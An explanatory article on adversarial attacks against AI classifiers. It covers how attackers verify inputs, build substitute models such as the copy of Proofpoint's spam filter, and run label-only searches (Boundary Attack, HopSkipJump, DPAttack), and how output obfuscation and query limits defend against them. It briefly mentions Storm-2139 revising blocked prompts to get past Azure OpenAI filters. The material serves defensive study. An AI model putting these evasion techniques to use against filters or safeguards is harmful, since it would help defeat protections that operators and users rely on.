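# How attackers check whether an adversarial input worked, and how obscured outputs make checking harder

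## What an attacker learns from a returned output

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that an AI system gives a wrong or forbidden output. The change may be a faint pattern added to a photograph, a few swapped words that get an email past a spam filter, or a phrasing that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker also needs to check that the input has the intended effect. This step, called verification, usually involves sending the input to the system and reading the output.

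The operator of a system can make the attack harder by returning less detail, or altered detail, so that an attacker learns less from each output. Security researchers call this output obfuscation, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists it as a defence. Honest users receive the same outputs, so their results are also less detailed or less accurate. How much this hinders an attacker depends heavily on what they wanted the output for.

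Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of alcohol and runs every uploaded photograph through an image classifier with four classes: wine bottle, vase, jug and lamp. The model computes a score for its confidence in each class, and the four scores add up to 1. A wine seller alters a photograph slightly, hoping that the model will pick "vase". As described in MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data*, attackers usually keep such changes small or confine them to one area so that a person still sees the picture as it was. The seller needs this because buyers must still see wine. But since both photographs also look like a bottle of wine to the seller, only the model's output can show whether the alteration worked.

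An upload and the output returned for it make up one query. Feedback is anything in that output that the seller can use to judge how close the attempt came to success.

### One check or a long search

One way the seller can use feedback is as a final check on a finished photograph. The seller uploads it, sees whether the listing goes up, and stops. This may take only one query. According to MITRE, attackers do this to gain confidence before acting in a live setting where other people may notice a failure. A seller whose first real attempt fails may lose the account.

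The attacker's other use for the output is to guide a search. The seller starts with a photograph that the model still classifies correctly, makes a small change, uploads the result, and reads the output to decide whether to keep the change, then repeats the process. *Input threats*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes attackers first searching for inputs that mislead a classifier and then using them. It warns that the search can be very intensive.

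OWASP also gives rough query counts for estimating risk. An attacker who knows nothing about the inside of the model typically needs thousands of queries, while one with full knowledge needs about a tenth as many. Adversarial patches (visible changes confined to one spot, such as a sticker) take tens of queries. An attack prepared on a similar model needs no queries to the target. These are rules of thumb, and real attacks vary a lot around them. Still, a defence that makes thousands of queries impractical may do nothing against an attack that takes thirty.

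An attacker can use outputs both to improve an input and to check whether it works. In practice these uses overlap, because the last query of the search is also the final check. PromptRiskDB's *Verify Attack*, a third-party page that republishes case studies from MITRE's catalogue, describes a 2020 exercise at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company's researchers tried to evade a model that detects network traffic between malware and its operators. They built a detector that performed about as well as the company's production model, crafted samples, queried the detector, and adjusted the samples until the detector missed them.

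A search also leaves a pattern of repeated uploads, while a final check takes only one. The marketplace operator would see one account uploading hundreds of nearly identical bottle images. OWASP recommends looking for this pattern by clustering each user's inputs and measuring how similar they are. It advises comparing inputs over a long period, because attackers can alternate their probes with unrelated requests. This detection can affect honest users too, since someone who tests a system methodically for legitimate reasons produces much the same pattern.

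### What a score gives away

The most useful number for the seller is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. When the margin falls below zero, a wrong class has the top score and the classifier misclassifies the input.

Suppose the original photograph gets 0.63 for wine bottle and 0.23 for vase, a margin of 0.63 − 0.23 = 0.40. The seller lightens one small spot, and the scores become 0.59 and 0.24, a margin of 0.35. The model still classifies the photograph as a wine bottle, but the seller now knows that lightening this spot helps and that it closed an eighth of the original margin. Darkening the spot instead might have raised the margin to 0.45, which would have been just as informative because it would have shown that the opposite change helps.

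If the marketplace returns a label-only output, meaning the chosen class and no score, the seller sees "wine bottle" for the original, the better version and the worse one. The model's internal scores still differ, but the seller can't tell from the output which version is better.

A simplified example shows how many more queries the seller may need without scores. Suppose the seller can lighten or darken each of nine spots in the photograph. At each spot, one choice lowers the margin by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.05. Getting all nine right brings the margin to 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the model is fooled. With one wrong, the margin is 0.05 and the model still returns "wine bottle". With scores, the seller settles one spot per query and finishes in about ten queries. With labels alone, every combination except the winning one returns the same label, so the seller may have to try all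 2⁹ = 512. With twenty spots and correspondingly smaller steps, the counts would be about twenty queries with scores and more than a million with labels alone.

This example overstates the benefit of hiding scores, because a competent attacker would not try every combination. OWASP points out that attackers can approximate the hidden confidence by submitting many similar inputs and watching for the point where the output changes, which lets them search using labels alone. OWASP therefore compares hiding scores to gradient masking, in which a defender hides the signal that attackers follow without making the model harder to fool. It calls gradient masking fragile when a defender relies on it alone.

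Hiding scores makes the search longer, often much longer, but barely affects the final check. For that check, the seller only needs to know whether the model now answers something other than "wine bottle", and the label shows this. The marketplace can't easily withhold that information, because honest sellers need to know the decision about their listings.

Output obfuscation and query limits work better together, because obfuscation increases the number of queries an attacker needs and a limit makes the attacker wait between them. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries against a service that allows one per minute takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week, which leaves time for someone to notice. Under the same limit, the ten-query search with scores takes ten minutes.

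### From all scores to a misleading answer

Operators have options besides returning scores or withholding them. The table lists outputs from most to least informative, using the marketplace photograph before and after the one useful change.

| What the service returns | Original photograph | After one useful change | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | wine bottle 0.63, vase 0.23, jug 0.10, lamp 0.04 | wine bottle 0.59, vase 0.24, jug 0.13, lamp 0.04 | The margin fell by 0.05, and jug gained the most |
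| Top two scores | wine bottle 0.63, vase 0.23 | wine bottle 0.59, vase 0.24 | The margin fell by 0.05 |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | Nothing yet |
| Label only | "wine bottle" | "wine bottle" | Nothing until the label changes |
| Blocked or not blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Nothing until a listing gets through |
| No visible outcome | "Received" | "Received" | Nothing, unless the result shows up elsewhere |
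| A misleading outcome | "Your listing is live", though buyers can't see it | The same | Something false |

Cutting the list to the top two scores achieves little in this case, because the margin uses only those two. The seller can no longer see the score for jug, though, which may be the easier class to target. Rounding is more effective because it completely hides a step of 0.05, but a seller who makes bigger changes, or makes several before checking, will eventually push a score across a rounding boundary and see it move.

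How much more a label tells an attacker than a bare "blocked" depends on the attacker's goal. OWASP separates untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do, from targeted ones, which need a particular wrong answer. A seller who needs a bottle filed under "vase" benefits from seeing the label, but one who only wants the listing to appear loses nothing when the service stops naming the class. Even a bare block can give an attacker enough to work with. MITRE records the case of Storm-2139, a group that used stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft reported that the group repeatedly revised prompts that the filters had blocked, and its customers obtained forbidden images.

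Only the outputs in the last two rows of the table interfere with the final check. If every upload gets the same "Received", the seller has to look for the result elsewhere, perhaps by searching the site from a second account. A misleading outcome interferes more, since the seller may stop working on a photograph that never fooled the model. Defenders of language models have tried something similar, returning harmless answers that only look like successful attacks. Both options also hurt honest users. Someone selling an actual vase, whose photograph the model has mistaken for wine, gets no sign that anything went wrong and so has no reason to appeal.

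Milder obfuscation also has drawbacks. For systems whose users need the model's confidence score, such as medical decision support, OWASP suggests rounding the score or adding a little noise instead of removing it. It also advises operators to test how much protection they gain, because that varies with the model, its training and its data.

An operator may also return more than it intends to. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers class scores that appear in logs or a service's responses even though the system doesn't need them and they weren't meant for the end user. The marketplace's page might show only "blocked" while the data sent to the seller's browser includes all four scores. The seller would then have the access described in the top row of the table without the operator realizing it.

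### Verification as a technique of its own

MITRE's catalogue treats the check as a separate step in an attack, called *Verify Attack*. According to the entry, an attacker can test an input on an offline copy of the target or through an inference API, the interface programs use to query a live model. Either way, the attacker gains confidence that the approach works and can choose when to use it. MITRE warns that the check may be hard to detect because it can take very few queries, and the operator sees none if the attacker tests on a copy.

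An attacker can test an input in one place and use it in another. They may verify it once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model, or verify it digitally and use it later in the physical world. If the marketplace's supplier also sold its classifier inside cameras that look for bottles at stadium gates, a visitor could test photographs of a disguised bottle on the marketplace and then walk up to the gate. The stadium's operator would see only one attempt, which would succeed. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that many applications run on the same few large general-purpose models, so attackers can find a weakness through one interface and then target other applications built on the same model. An operator may gain nothing by returning very little if another service returns full scores from the same model.

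The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue lists four defences against verification: output obfuscation, query limits, access control for stored models (which makes an offline copy harder to get), and access control for the live service. MITRE now calls the first two "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" and "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate", but PromptRiskDB still shows their older names, "Passive AI Output Obfuscation" and "Restrict Number of AI Model Queries".

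The new name is narrower because it covers only predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score, like the one at the marketplace. MITRE advises operators to return only what the application requires. They may withhold confidence scores, class rankings or labels, or reduce their precision. But MITRE applies "Verify Attack" to generative models and AI agents as well, so its advice on obscuring outputs now covers fewer kinds of system than the technique it is meant to hinder. The stated purpose of the advice is to make it harder to discover, extract or replicate a model and to optimise adversarial inputs by querying it. These all normally take many queries, which fits the distinction between searching and checking. MITRE adds one sentence on verification, stating that obfuscation reduces an attacker's ability to verify an attack, but doesn't estimate by how much.

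The concrete techniques appear where MITRE recommends output obfuscation against other attacks, such as copying a model or working out what data went into its training:

- Showing fewer results, such as the top two classes in place of all four.
- Using less specific classes, for instance "container" for both vase and jug.
- Reducing the precision of numbers.
- Randomized smoothing, in which the system classifies many randomly disturbed copies of an input and returns the most common answer, so that one small change to the input has less effect on the output.

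The first three match or nearly match rows of the table. All of them reduce the feedback from each query, but a seller can still upload one finished photograph and see whether it appears.

MITRE is more open about the limits of the second defence, which can cap queries by user, access key or device. A cap raises the time and cost of optimising an input or verifying an attack. Attackers can get around it by spreading requests over several accounts or using stolen credentials, so operators have to watch for that as well. MITRE also states that caps may not protect against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model.

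## A spam filter that exposed its scores, and attacks tested on a copy

In 2019 two security consultants, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, copied part of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial spam filter. The filter wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it processed. They collected those scores, trained their own model on them, and used it to work out which words made an email look safer to the real filter. A model that imitates a target in this way is called a substitute model, and an attacker can test inputs on it without being seen.

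### Scores in the headers

Email headers are lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide from the reader. Proofpoint's spam filter added a header, X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details, that contained details of how it had scored the message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes how an outsider could obtain this header. The outsider sends an email to a nonexistent address at a company that uses the filter. The filter scores the email, adds the header and passes the email to the company's own mail server, which can't deliver it and sends back a bounce message that includes the header.

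In the notes to the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) state that their purpose was to steal scored datasets and build a "copy-cat model for abuse". According to MITRE's case study, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and saved each text with its scores. The headers held several scores, so they used simple correlations to find the one that best reflected the filter's overall assessment of an email. They chose "mlxlogscore", which usually lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer emails.

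They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. They searched this copy of the filter for influential words and found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, while "software", "99" and "unsub" were associated with bad ones. An attacker guessing by hand would be unlikely to try "tyson". The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

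The work was part of a broader talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September. The talk covered how red teams (people hired to attack a system to test it) could use machine learning themselves.

### How serious the flaw was

The leak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), published on 30 March 2020, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. It describes only how an attacker can build a copy from the header scores and craft emails that receive preferable scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". MITRE goes further and says the emails bypassed the filter, but its case study doesn't give the number that got through.

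Proofpoint disputed the practical effect. It said the score the researchers had copied was an interim value, which the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also said most customers ran a second engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of emails wouldn't match it. The company added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the copied engine had no role in detecting viruses or malware.

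These objections weaken the claim of a bypass, because a better interim score doesn't guarantee delivery, but they don't affect the claim that outsiders could copy the scoring model. Proofpoint listed all versions of Email Protection as affected.

The severity rating was 3.7 out of 10, or "low". INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a rating of 4.3, or "medium", under an older version of the same scale. Proofpoint's rating was based on a small loss of confidentiality, no loss of integrity, and an attack that is hard to carry out. It therefore reflects the exposure of some scores, but not any spam that the exposure helped to deliver. NIST filed the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", which is an odd fit because the product disclosed too much but compared nothing wrongly. The catalogue's categories came from ordinary software, where a number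 in a header rarely helps anyone rebuild the program that produced it.

Proofpoint mainly recommended checking that a recipient exists before passing an email on, which stops the bounce messages. This wouldn't stop someone with a mailbox behind the filter, who can read the headers of whatever arrives. Customers could also remove the header. Proofpoint said that removing it didn't affect how well the filter worked, but that customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in their other systems. Honest users would therefore have lost a diagnostic tool if the header were removed, a fairly small loss compared with those in the other cases of output obfuscation in later sections.

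### What a copy changes

To search on the live filter, the attacker has to send one email per variation. With a copy, the attacker can try 100,000 variations overnight on a laptop, where query limits don't apply and the operator can't see the attempts.

Removing the scores later stops new ones from leaking, but the attacker keeps the old emails, their scores and the trained copy. The researchers had also published their code. A defender can still change the model so that the copy gradually stops matching it. Proofpoint's frequent updates help, although its response doesn't include a measurement of how quickly a copy would go out of date. The new rules added every five minutes may target particular spam campaigns and barely change the score for an ordinary word like "asset".

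Hiding scores after a leak also makes the copy harder to update. If the filter changes, the attacker has to retrain the copy on less informative data, such as whether an email reached the inbox or the spam folder.

In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a conference talk given while Pearce led a red team at Microsoft, Pearce and Severi (2021) called copying a model the most fundamental attack and advised using it "all the time". One advantage they listed is that the queries used to make the copy needn't contain adversarial examples, so a monitor that looks for manipulated inputs has little to detect. They told attackers to look for Proofpoint's headers and similar ones, and for numbers in seemingly arbitrary places.

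MITRE also records an exercise in which researchers switched on detailed logging in the security company Cylance's malware detector and found the model's reputation scores in the logs. They used the scores to work out which attributes of a file raised or lowered its rating. They also discovered a second model that could overrule the first, and combined attributes of harmless files with malware to get past both.

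### Copies trained from labels alone

Proofpoint's scores made copying easier, but an attacker can also build a useful copy without scores. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) is the standard demonstration. The first target was a model hosted by MetaMind, which trained classifiers online for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier on them without revealing its design. The classifier labelled 94.97% of digits correctly and returned only the label.

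To build a copy, the researchers started one version with 150 images from a standard dataset, none of which MetaMind had trained on, and another with 100 digits they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. They sent these to MetaMind, recorded the labels, and trained a first rough copy. For each image, they then made a new version, shifted slightly in the direction to which the copy's answer was most sensitive, and asked MetaMind to label it. This gave them more examples near the boundaries where one digit turns into another. Each round doubled the set, so after six rounds the 100 drawn digits had grown to 6,400 images. When they tried images altered with random noise instead, the copy failed to learn.

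The finished copies read digits poorly. The one that started from the dataset was right 81.20% of the time, and the one that started from the trackpad drawings was right 67.00% of the time. The researchers then altered 10,000 digits to fool each copy, changing the brightness of pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sent the results to MetaMind. Its classifier got 84.24% of the first batch wrong and 78.72% of the second. It misread about 5% of unaltered digits, so a few of these errors would have happened anyway, but the attack clearly caused most of them. Even a copy that misread a third of ordinary digits was useful for fooling the original, because a copy only has to be right about which changes push an image towards a boundary.

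Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon and Google. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and used only the labels. They built two kinds of copy, a neural network and a simpler logistic regression model. The table shows the share of altered digits that each company's model got wrong.

| Queries used to train the copy | Amazon, neural network copy | Amazon, logistic regression copy | Google, neural network copy | Google, logistic regression copy |
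|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a refined choice of queries | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, the logistic regression copy did better than the neural network on both services. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a form of logistic regression, which probably helped the copy there. The researchers couldn't find out what Google used. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), applied the method to other kinds of classifier, using simpler copies and fewer queries.

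Unlike the search in the previous section, this method needs its queries only once, to train the copy. Papernot and colleagues used a copy trained on 800 queries to alter 10,000 digits, or less than one training query for every ten digits. A limit of one query per minute would stretch the 800 queries over about 13 hours, but it wouldn't slow the attacker after that unless they returned to the live system.

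### When an input fools only the copy

The attack depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another trained for the same task. Transfer happens because models trained on similar examples tend to have similar decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues reported in an appendix that the directions in which their copies were most sensitive correlated with those of the targets.

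Suppose a spam filter blocks emails that score below 500, and a draft scores 440 on both the filter and the attacker's copy of it. On the copy, removing "unsub" adds 40 points and inserting "asset" adds 30, for a total of 510. If the same changes add 55 and 10 points on the real filter, the draft scores 505 and gets through, even though the copy had both values wrong. But if they add 40 and 15, the draft scores only 495 and is blocked. The copy gives 510 in both cases, so the attacker can't use it to tell whether the email will get through.

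An attacker can allow for such errors by aiming well past the boundary. In one set of tests by Papernot and colleagues, altering about 7% of an image's pixels fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average, and altering about 29% raised this to 55.53%. But a person is more likely to notice the larger change.

The researchers also attacked a traffic sign classifier that they had trained themselves. Altered signs fooled copies of the classifier more than 98% of the time, but fooled the classifier itself between 64% and 69% of the time, depending on the copy. Roughly one in three inputs that worked on a copy would therefore have failed against the target.

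The gap was much wider when the target was a digit classifier trained on altered digits as well as normal ones, a defence called adversarial training. When both the training and the attack used changes of up to 0.3, 93.55% of the attacks fooled the copy but only 1.31% fooled the target. An attacker who relied on the copy would have greatly overestimated how often the attack worked.

The same defence did much worse when the training used smaller changes of up to 0.15. Attacks prepared directly on the target, with full knowledge of it, succeeded 10.12% of the time, while attacks prepared on the copy succeeded 38.54% of the time. The difference came from gradient masking: training on small changes had hidden the signal that a direct attack follows. The copy had learned only from labels and still had that signal. Defensive distillation, another defence, failed in the same way, blocking the direct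 attack but not attacks prepared on a copy.

This is good evidence that a defender can't rely on keeping scores or the model's internals secret, and that making the model harder to fool helps. The exact rates are much less useful today. They come from decade-old tests on small classifiers of digits and traffic signs, and the researchers knew each model's task and had suitable images to start from. The rates don't show how often an input prepared on a copy would fool a current spam filter or a frontier language model.

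MITRE describes a later test on Kaspersky's commercial malware detector, which extracts features from a file on the user's computer and sends them to a model in the cloud for a decision. Researchers scanned harmless and malicious files with the product, trained a copy of the model on the verdicts, and reverse-engineered the software on the computer to learn which features it used. They then altered malware to get past the copy and tested it on the real product. Most of the altered files evaded the product's model.

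### A final check on the live system

An attacker with a copy still has a reason to query the target, since an input that fools the copy may not fool the target, but needs far fewer queries than before. At the lowest rate for the traffic signs, 64% of altered images fooled the target. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, three in a row would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker with a handful of prepared inputs could expect to find one that works within a few queries, and would need only the target's label to recognise it.

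Microsoft's red team made such a check even though it had the real model, so its inputs did not have to transfer from one model to a different one. In the exercise, which MITRE lists as a case study, the team used a valid account to enter the network behind an internal Azure service, then found and took the model's file and its training data. It prepared adversarial inputs offline and submitted them to the production system through an exposed API to confirm that they worked. It then carried out the attack by sending the same inputs again.

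This check is useful because a production system may run a newer version of the model than the stolen file, process inputs differently before they reach the model, or apply other rules afterwards. The check tests for all of these differences at once. It was also the defender's last chance to detect the attack in advance.

### Testing malware without the vendor watching

Malware authors used a commercial service called AVCheck for the same purpose. It let them test whether antivirus products detected a file without alerting the products' makers. SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* describes it as one of the largest services of its kind. Its users didn't need to build a substitute model, because antivirus companies distribute their software to anyone who wants it. The Dutch police said such services abuse legal antivirus software.

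INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* describes how criminals usually tested malware before releasing it. They first disguised it with a "crypting" service, which alters a program so that antivirus software is less likely to recognise it. They then checked it on AVCheck or a similar site, and released it only if it went undetected. This requires only a verdict of "detected" or "not detected", which antivirus companies can't withhold because their products are meant to tell customers about dangerous files.

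A vendor can see more of an attacker's testing with a product designed like Kaspersky's, because each decision by the cloud model requires a message to the vendor's servers. The vendor still has to recognise the tests among genuine scans. In that exercise, the part of the software on the user's computer also revealed which features mattered.

On 27 May 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported, the United States worked with Dutch and Finnish authorities to seize the domain of the testing service AVCheck and three domains that belonged to crypting services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators had made undercover purchases from the sites and analysed what they bought. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users, and said that the investigation had produced key evidence about the users and administrators. Testing through AVCheck had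 hidden these users from antivirus companies, but it also let one investigation gather evidence on many of them.

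## Image classifiers that return only a label

An attacker without a copy of an image classifier can still search for an adversarial input by querying the live service, but the search takes longer when the service doesn't return scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much longer by attacking one classifier with three different amounts of feedback.

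The classifier was Inception-v3, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each test photograph, the researchers picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the model choose it. They changed each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The last column of the table gives the cost of their queries at $2.40 per 1,000, a price they quote from Clarifai, which sells image recognition.

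| What the model returned | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding every score except the top one made the search about four times as long, and hiding that one too, leaving only the label, multiplied its length by another 54. The label-only attack still worked on nine images out of ten, but the researchers tested it on just 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other versions.

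Most of the 54-fold increase comes from how the attack replaced the missing score. At each step, the attack with scores tries 50 slightly disturbed versions of the picture, measures how much each one raises or lowers the target class's score, and changes the picture in the direction that raised the score most. Without scores, the researchers estimated each missing score by disturbing the picture another 50 times and counting how often the model still returned the target label. This count can stand in for the score because a picture well inside the target class keeps its label under nearly all of these disturbances, while one near the edge often loses it. Each estimate therefore took 50 queries instead of one.

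An operator can also reveal more than it intends by returning several labels in order. Google Photos tagged pictures without showing scores, but Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still see each label's rank. If the attacker wants the label "vase" and it moves from fifth place to third, the attacker knows that the last change helped.

### Skiers labelled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels for the contents of a picture, each with a confidence score. The scores didn't add up to 1, the number of labels varied, and Google didn't publish the full list of possible labels.

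The researchers wanted Google's service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog". This label didn't appear in the output for the original photograph, so they had no score to guide their changes. They therefore started with a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, adjusting the picture to keep "dog" in the output. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "Dog" with a score of 91%.

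The attack on Google's service was good evidence in 2018 that returning only some of the scores doesn't stop an attack on a commercial service. It gave little evidence of how difficult such an attack is, because the researchers showed one example, didn't report how many queries it took, and allowed changes to the image twice as large as in their ImageNet tests. They also used the scores that Google returned, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do with labels alone.

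### Finding the boundary by halving

Starting from the wrong class also works without scores. Suppose the wine seller from the marketplace now gets only a label for each upload. The seller has a photograph of a wine bottle and another of a real vase, and can blend them in a photo editor in any proportion from 0% to 100% vase. Somewhere in between, the model's label changes from "wine bottle" to "vase". Suppose this happens at 30% vase, which the seller doesn't know.

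1. The seller uploads the 50% blend. The model returns "vase", so the boundary lies between 0% and 50%.
2. The 25% blend returns "wine bottle", so the boundary lies between 25% and 50%.
3. The 37.5% blend returns "vase", which leaves 25% to 37.5%.
4. The 31.25% blend returns "vase", which leaves 25% to 31.25%.

Every query halves the remaining interval. After ten queries, it is 1/1024 of the starting distance, or about 0.1%. If the two photographs differ by 200 brightness steps at some pixel, the seller knows the boundary there to within 0.2 of a step, which is finer than an ordinary image file can record. Another ten queries would narrow the interval to less than a millionth of the starting distance.

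The seller has used ten labels to find the distance to the boundary along this particular line. A smaller distance means the picture needs less change, so the seller can use the distance much like a score. The drawback is that finding it takes about ten queries.

The blend at the boundary still isn't usable, because a buyer would see a ghostly vase over the bottle. The seller needs a boundary point much closer to the original photograph, and can't find one by halving along a single line.

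### Walking along the boundary

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a simple random walk that uses only the model's labels to find a misclassified picture close to the original. It starts from a picture that already gets a label the attacker wants. This can be random noise if any wrong label will do, or a picture of the target class if the attacker needs a particular label. The attack takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and checks the label. If the label is still one the attacker wants, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It discards any step that produces an unwanted label.

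The attack also uses the labels to choose its step size. Over short distances, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack shortens them.

With enough queries, the final changes were about as small as those from attacks with access to the model's internals. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the walk took 1.2 million queries on average before it stopped improving. An attacker who only wanted a change that people would barely notice needed far fewer. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, a picture that the classifier still labelled as a Dalmatian looked clearly like a cat.

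Brendel and colleagues also tested their attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the predicted name. It worked on the examples they showed, though these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet ones and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

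The random walk wastes information by discarding every step that puts the picture back in the correct class, since a failed step shows a direction to avoid. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) used both failed and successful steps to estimate the best direction.

Let x be a picture on the boundary. The attack chooses n random directions, u₁ to uₙ. Each is a pattern that makes some pixels lighter and others darker, and all have the same overall size. The attack adds each pattern to x, scaled down by a small number δ, and queries the result. The answer φ is +1 if the label is now wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimated direction is

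g = (1/n) × [φ(x + δu₁)u₁ + φ(x + δu₂)u₂ + … + φ(x + δuₙ)uₙ]

The attack keeps each pattern that produced a wrong label, reverses each pattern that produced the correct label, and averages the results.

To see why this works, suppose a picture has only two spots. The model labels it "vase" if the second spot gets lighter and "wine bottle" if it gets darker, and the first spot has no effect. The attacker doesn't know this and tries four random patterns.

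| Change to first and second spot | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| +0.60, +0.80 | "vase" | +0.60, +0.80 |
| +0.80, −0.60 | "wine bottle" | −0.80, +0.60 |
| +0.28, +0.96 | "vase" | +0.28, +0.96 |
| +0.28, −0.96 | "wine bottle" | −0.28, +0.96 |
| Average | | −0.05, +0.83 |

After the reversals, every entry for the second spot is positive, because any pattern that darkened it got the correct label and was reversed. These entries add up, while the entries for the first spot, which had no effect on the label, are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel. The average therefore points almost entirely towards lightening the second spot, so the attacker has found the right direction without seeing a score.

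The ImageNet pictures in these tests had about 150,000 colour values, and the attack began with only 100 random patterns, so a single estimate is very rough. Chen and colleagues proved that the estimate becomes correct on average as δ approaches zero, provided that x lies on the boundary.

That condition matters because a model's label typically changes only when the input is close to the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains. If the seller started from the middle of the vase class, the model would label all 100 patterns "vase" and the average would be random noise. HopSkipJump therefore repeatedly finds the boundary by halving, estimates a direction there, jumps that way into the wrong class, and halves again on a line back towards the original photograph. Each cycle usually ends closer to the original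 than the last. Since halving never lands exactly on the boundary, one label can be more common than the other, so the attack also subtracts the average answer from each φ to make the estimate less noisy.

### How the cost fell

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 model, counting any wrong label as success. After 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had typically changed each colour value by about 21 on a scale of 0 to 255, and HopSkipJump by about 1.5.

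Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest, although *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) still described HopSkipJump as the most advanced label-only attack. More recent methods change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, instead of estimating an exact direction. They search for the best combination by reversing the change for whole groups of pixels at once. *ADBA* (2024) describes one such method, which compares two candidate patterns at the same strength instead of measuring each one's exact distance to the boundary.

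*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the attack's starting point. Earlier attacks typically began with random noise, an unrelated picture or the same change at every pixel. DPAttack first uses the coarse and fine patterns in the original photograph to guess, without any queries, which changes are likely to affect a classifier. It then flips groups of pixels that follow the pattern of the guess, instead of dividing the picture into equal parts.

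The table shows label-only attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Each size is the largest change to any colour value, with colour values ranging from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Queries allowed per image | Size of the change | Images fooled with a change of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | 1,000 | median 0.262 | less than half |
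| Boundary Attack (2017) | 20,000 | median 0.030 | more than half |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 1,000 | median 0.057 | less than half |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 20,000 | median 0.007 | more than half |
| ADBA (2024) | 1,000 | at most 0.05 | 93.5%, median 97 queries |
| DPAttack (2026) | 1,000 | at most 0.05 | 97.5%, median 36 queries |

The medians in the last two rows include only images on which the attack succeeded. The averages were higher, at 163 queries for ADBA and 131 for DPAttack, because a few images took many more. With a limit of 50 queries per image, DPAttack fooled the model on 55% of images and ADBA on 22.5%.

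The comparison between old and new attacks is less certain than the one between ADBA and DPAttack. The Boundary Attack looks especially weak here because its inventors designed it to reduce the overall change to a picture, not the largest change to a single value. Liu and colleagues also reported that HopSkipJump fooled the model on only 21% of photographs within 5,000 queries when they ran it. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' median change of 0.017 after the same number of queries, which means that well over half their photographs met the 0.05 limit. Different settings may explain the conflict. The newer attacks are probably much faster, but perhaps not by as much as Liu and colleagues' figures suggest.

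Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack on four commercial services, with changes of up to 0.05. It succeeded on every photograph they tried with Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, on 90% with Baidu and on 75% with Tencent, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. These rates may be high partly because the test was easy. The services choose from many overlapping labels, and Google's output for the altered image of skiers included both "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal". If an attack only has to change the top label, swapping one of these for the other could count as a success, even though it would hardly matter to anyone using the service.

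### What hiding the scores costs an attacker now

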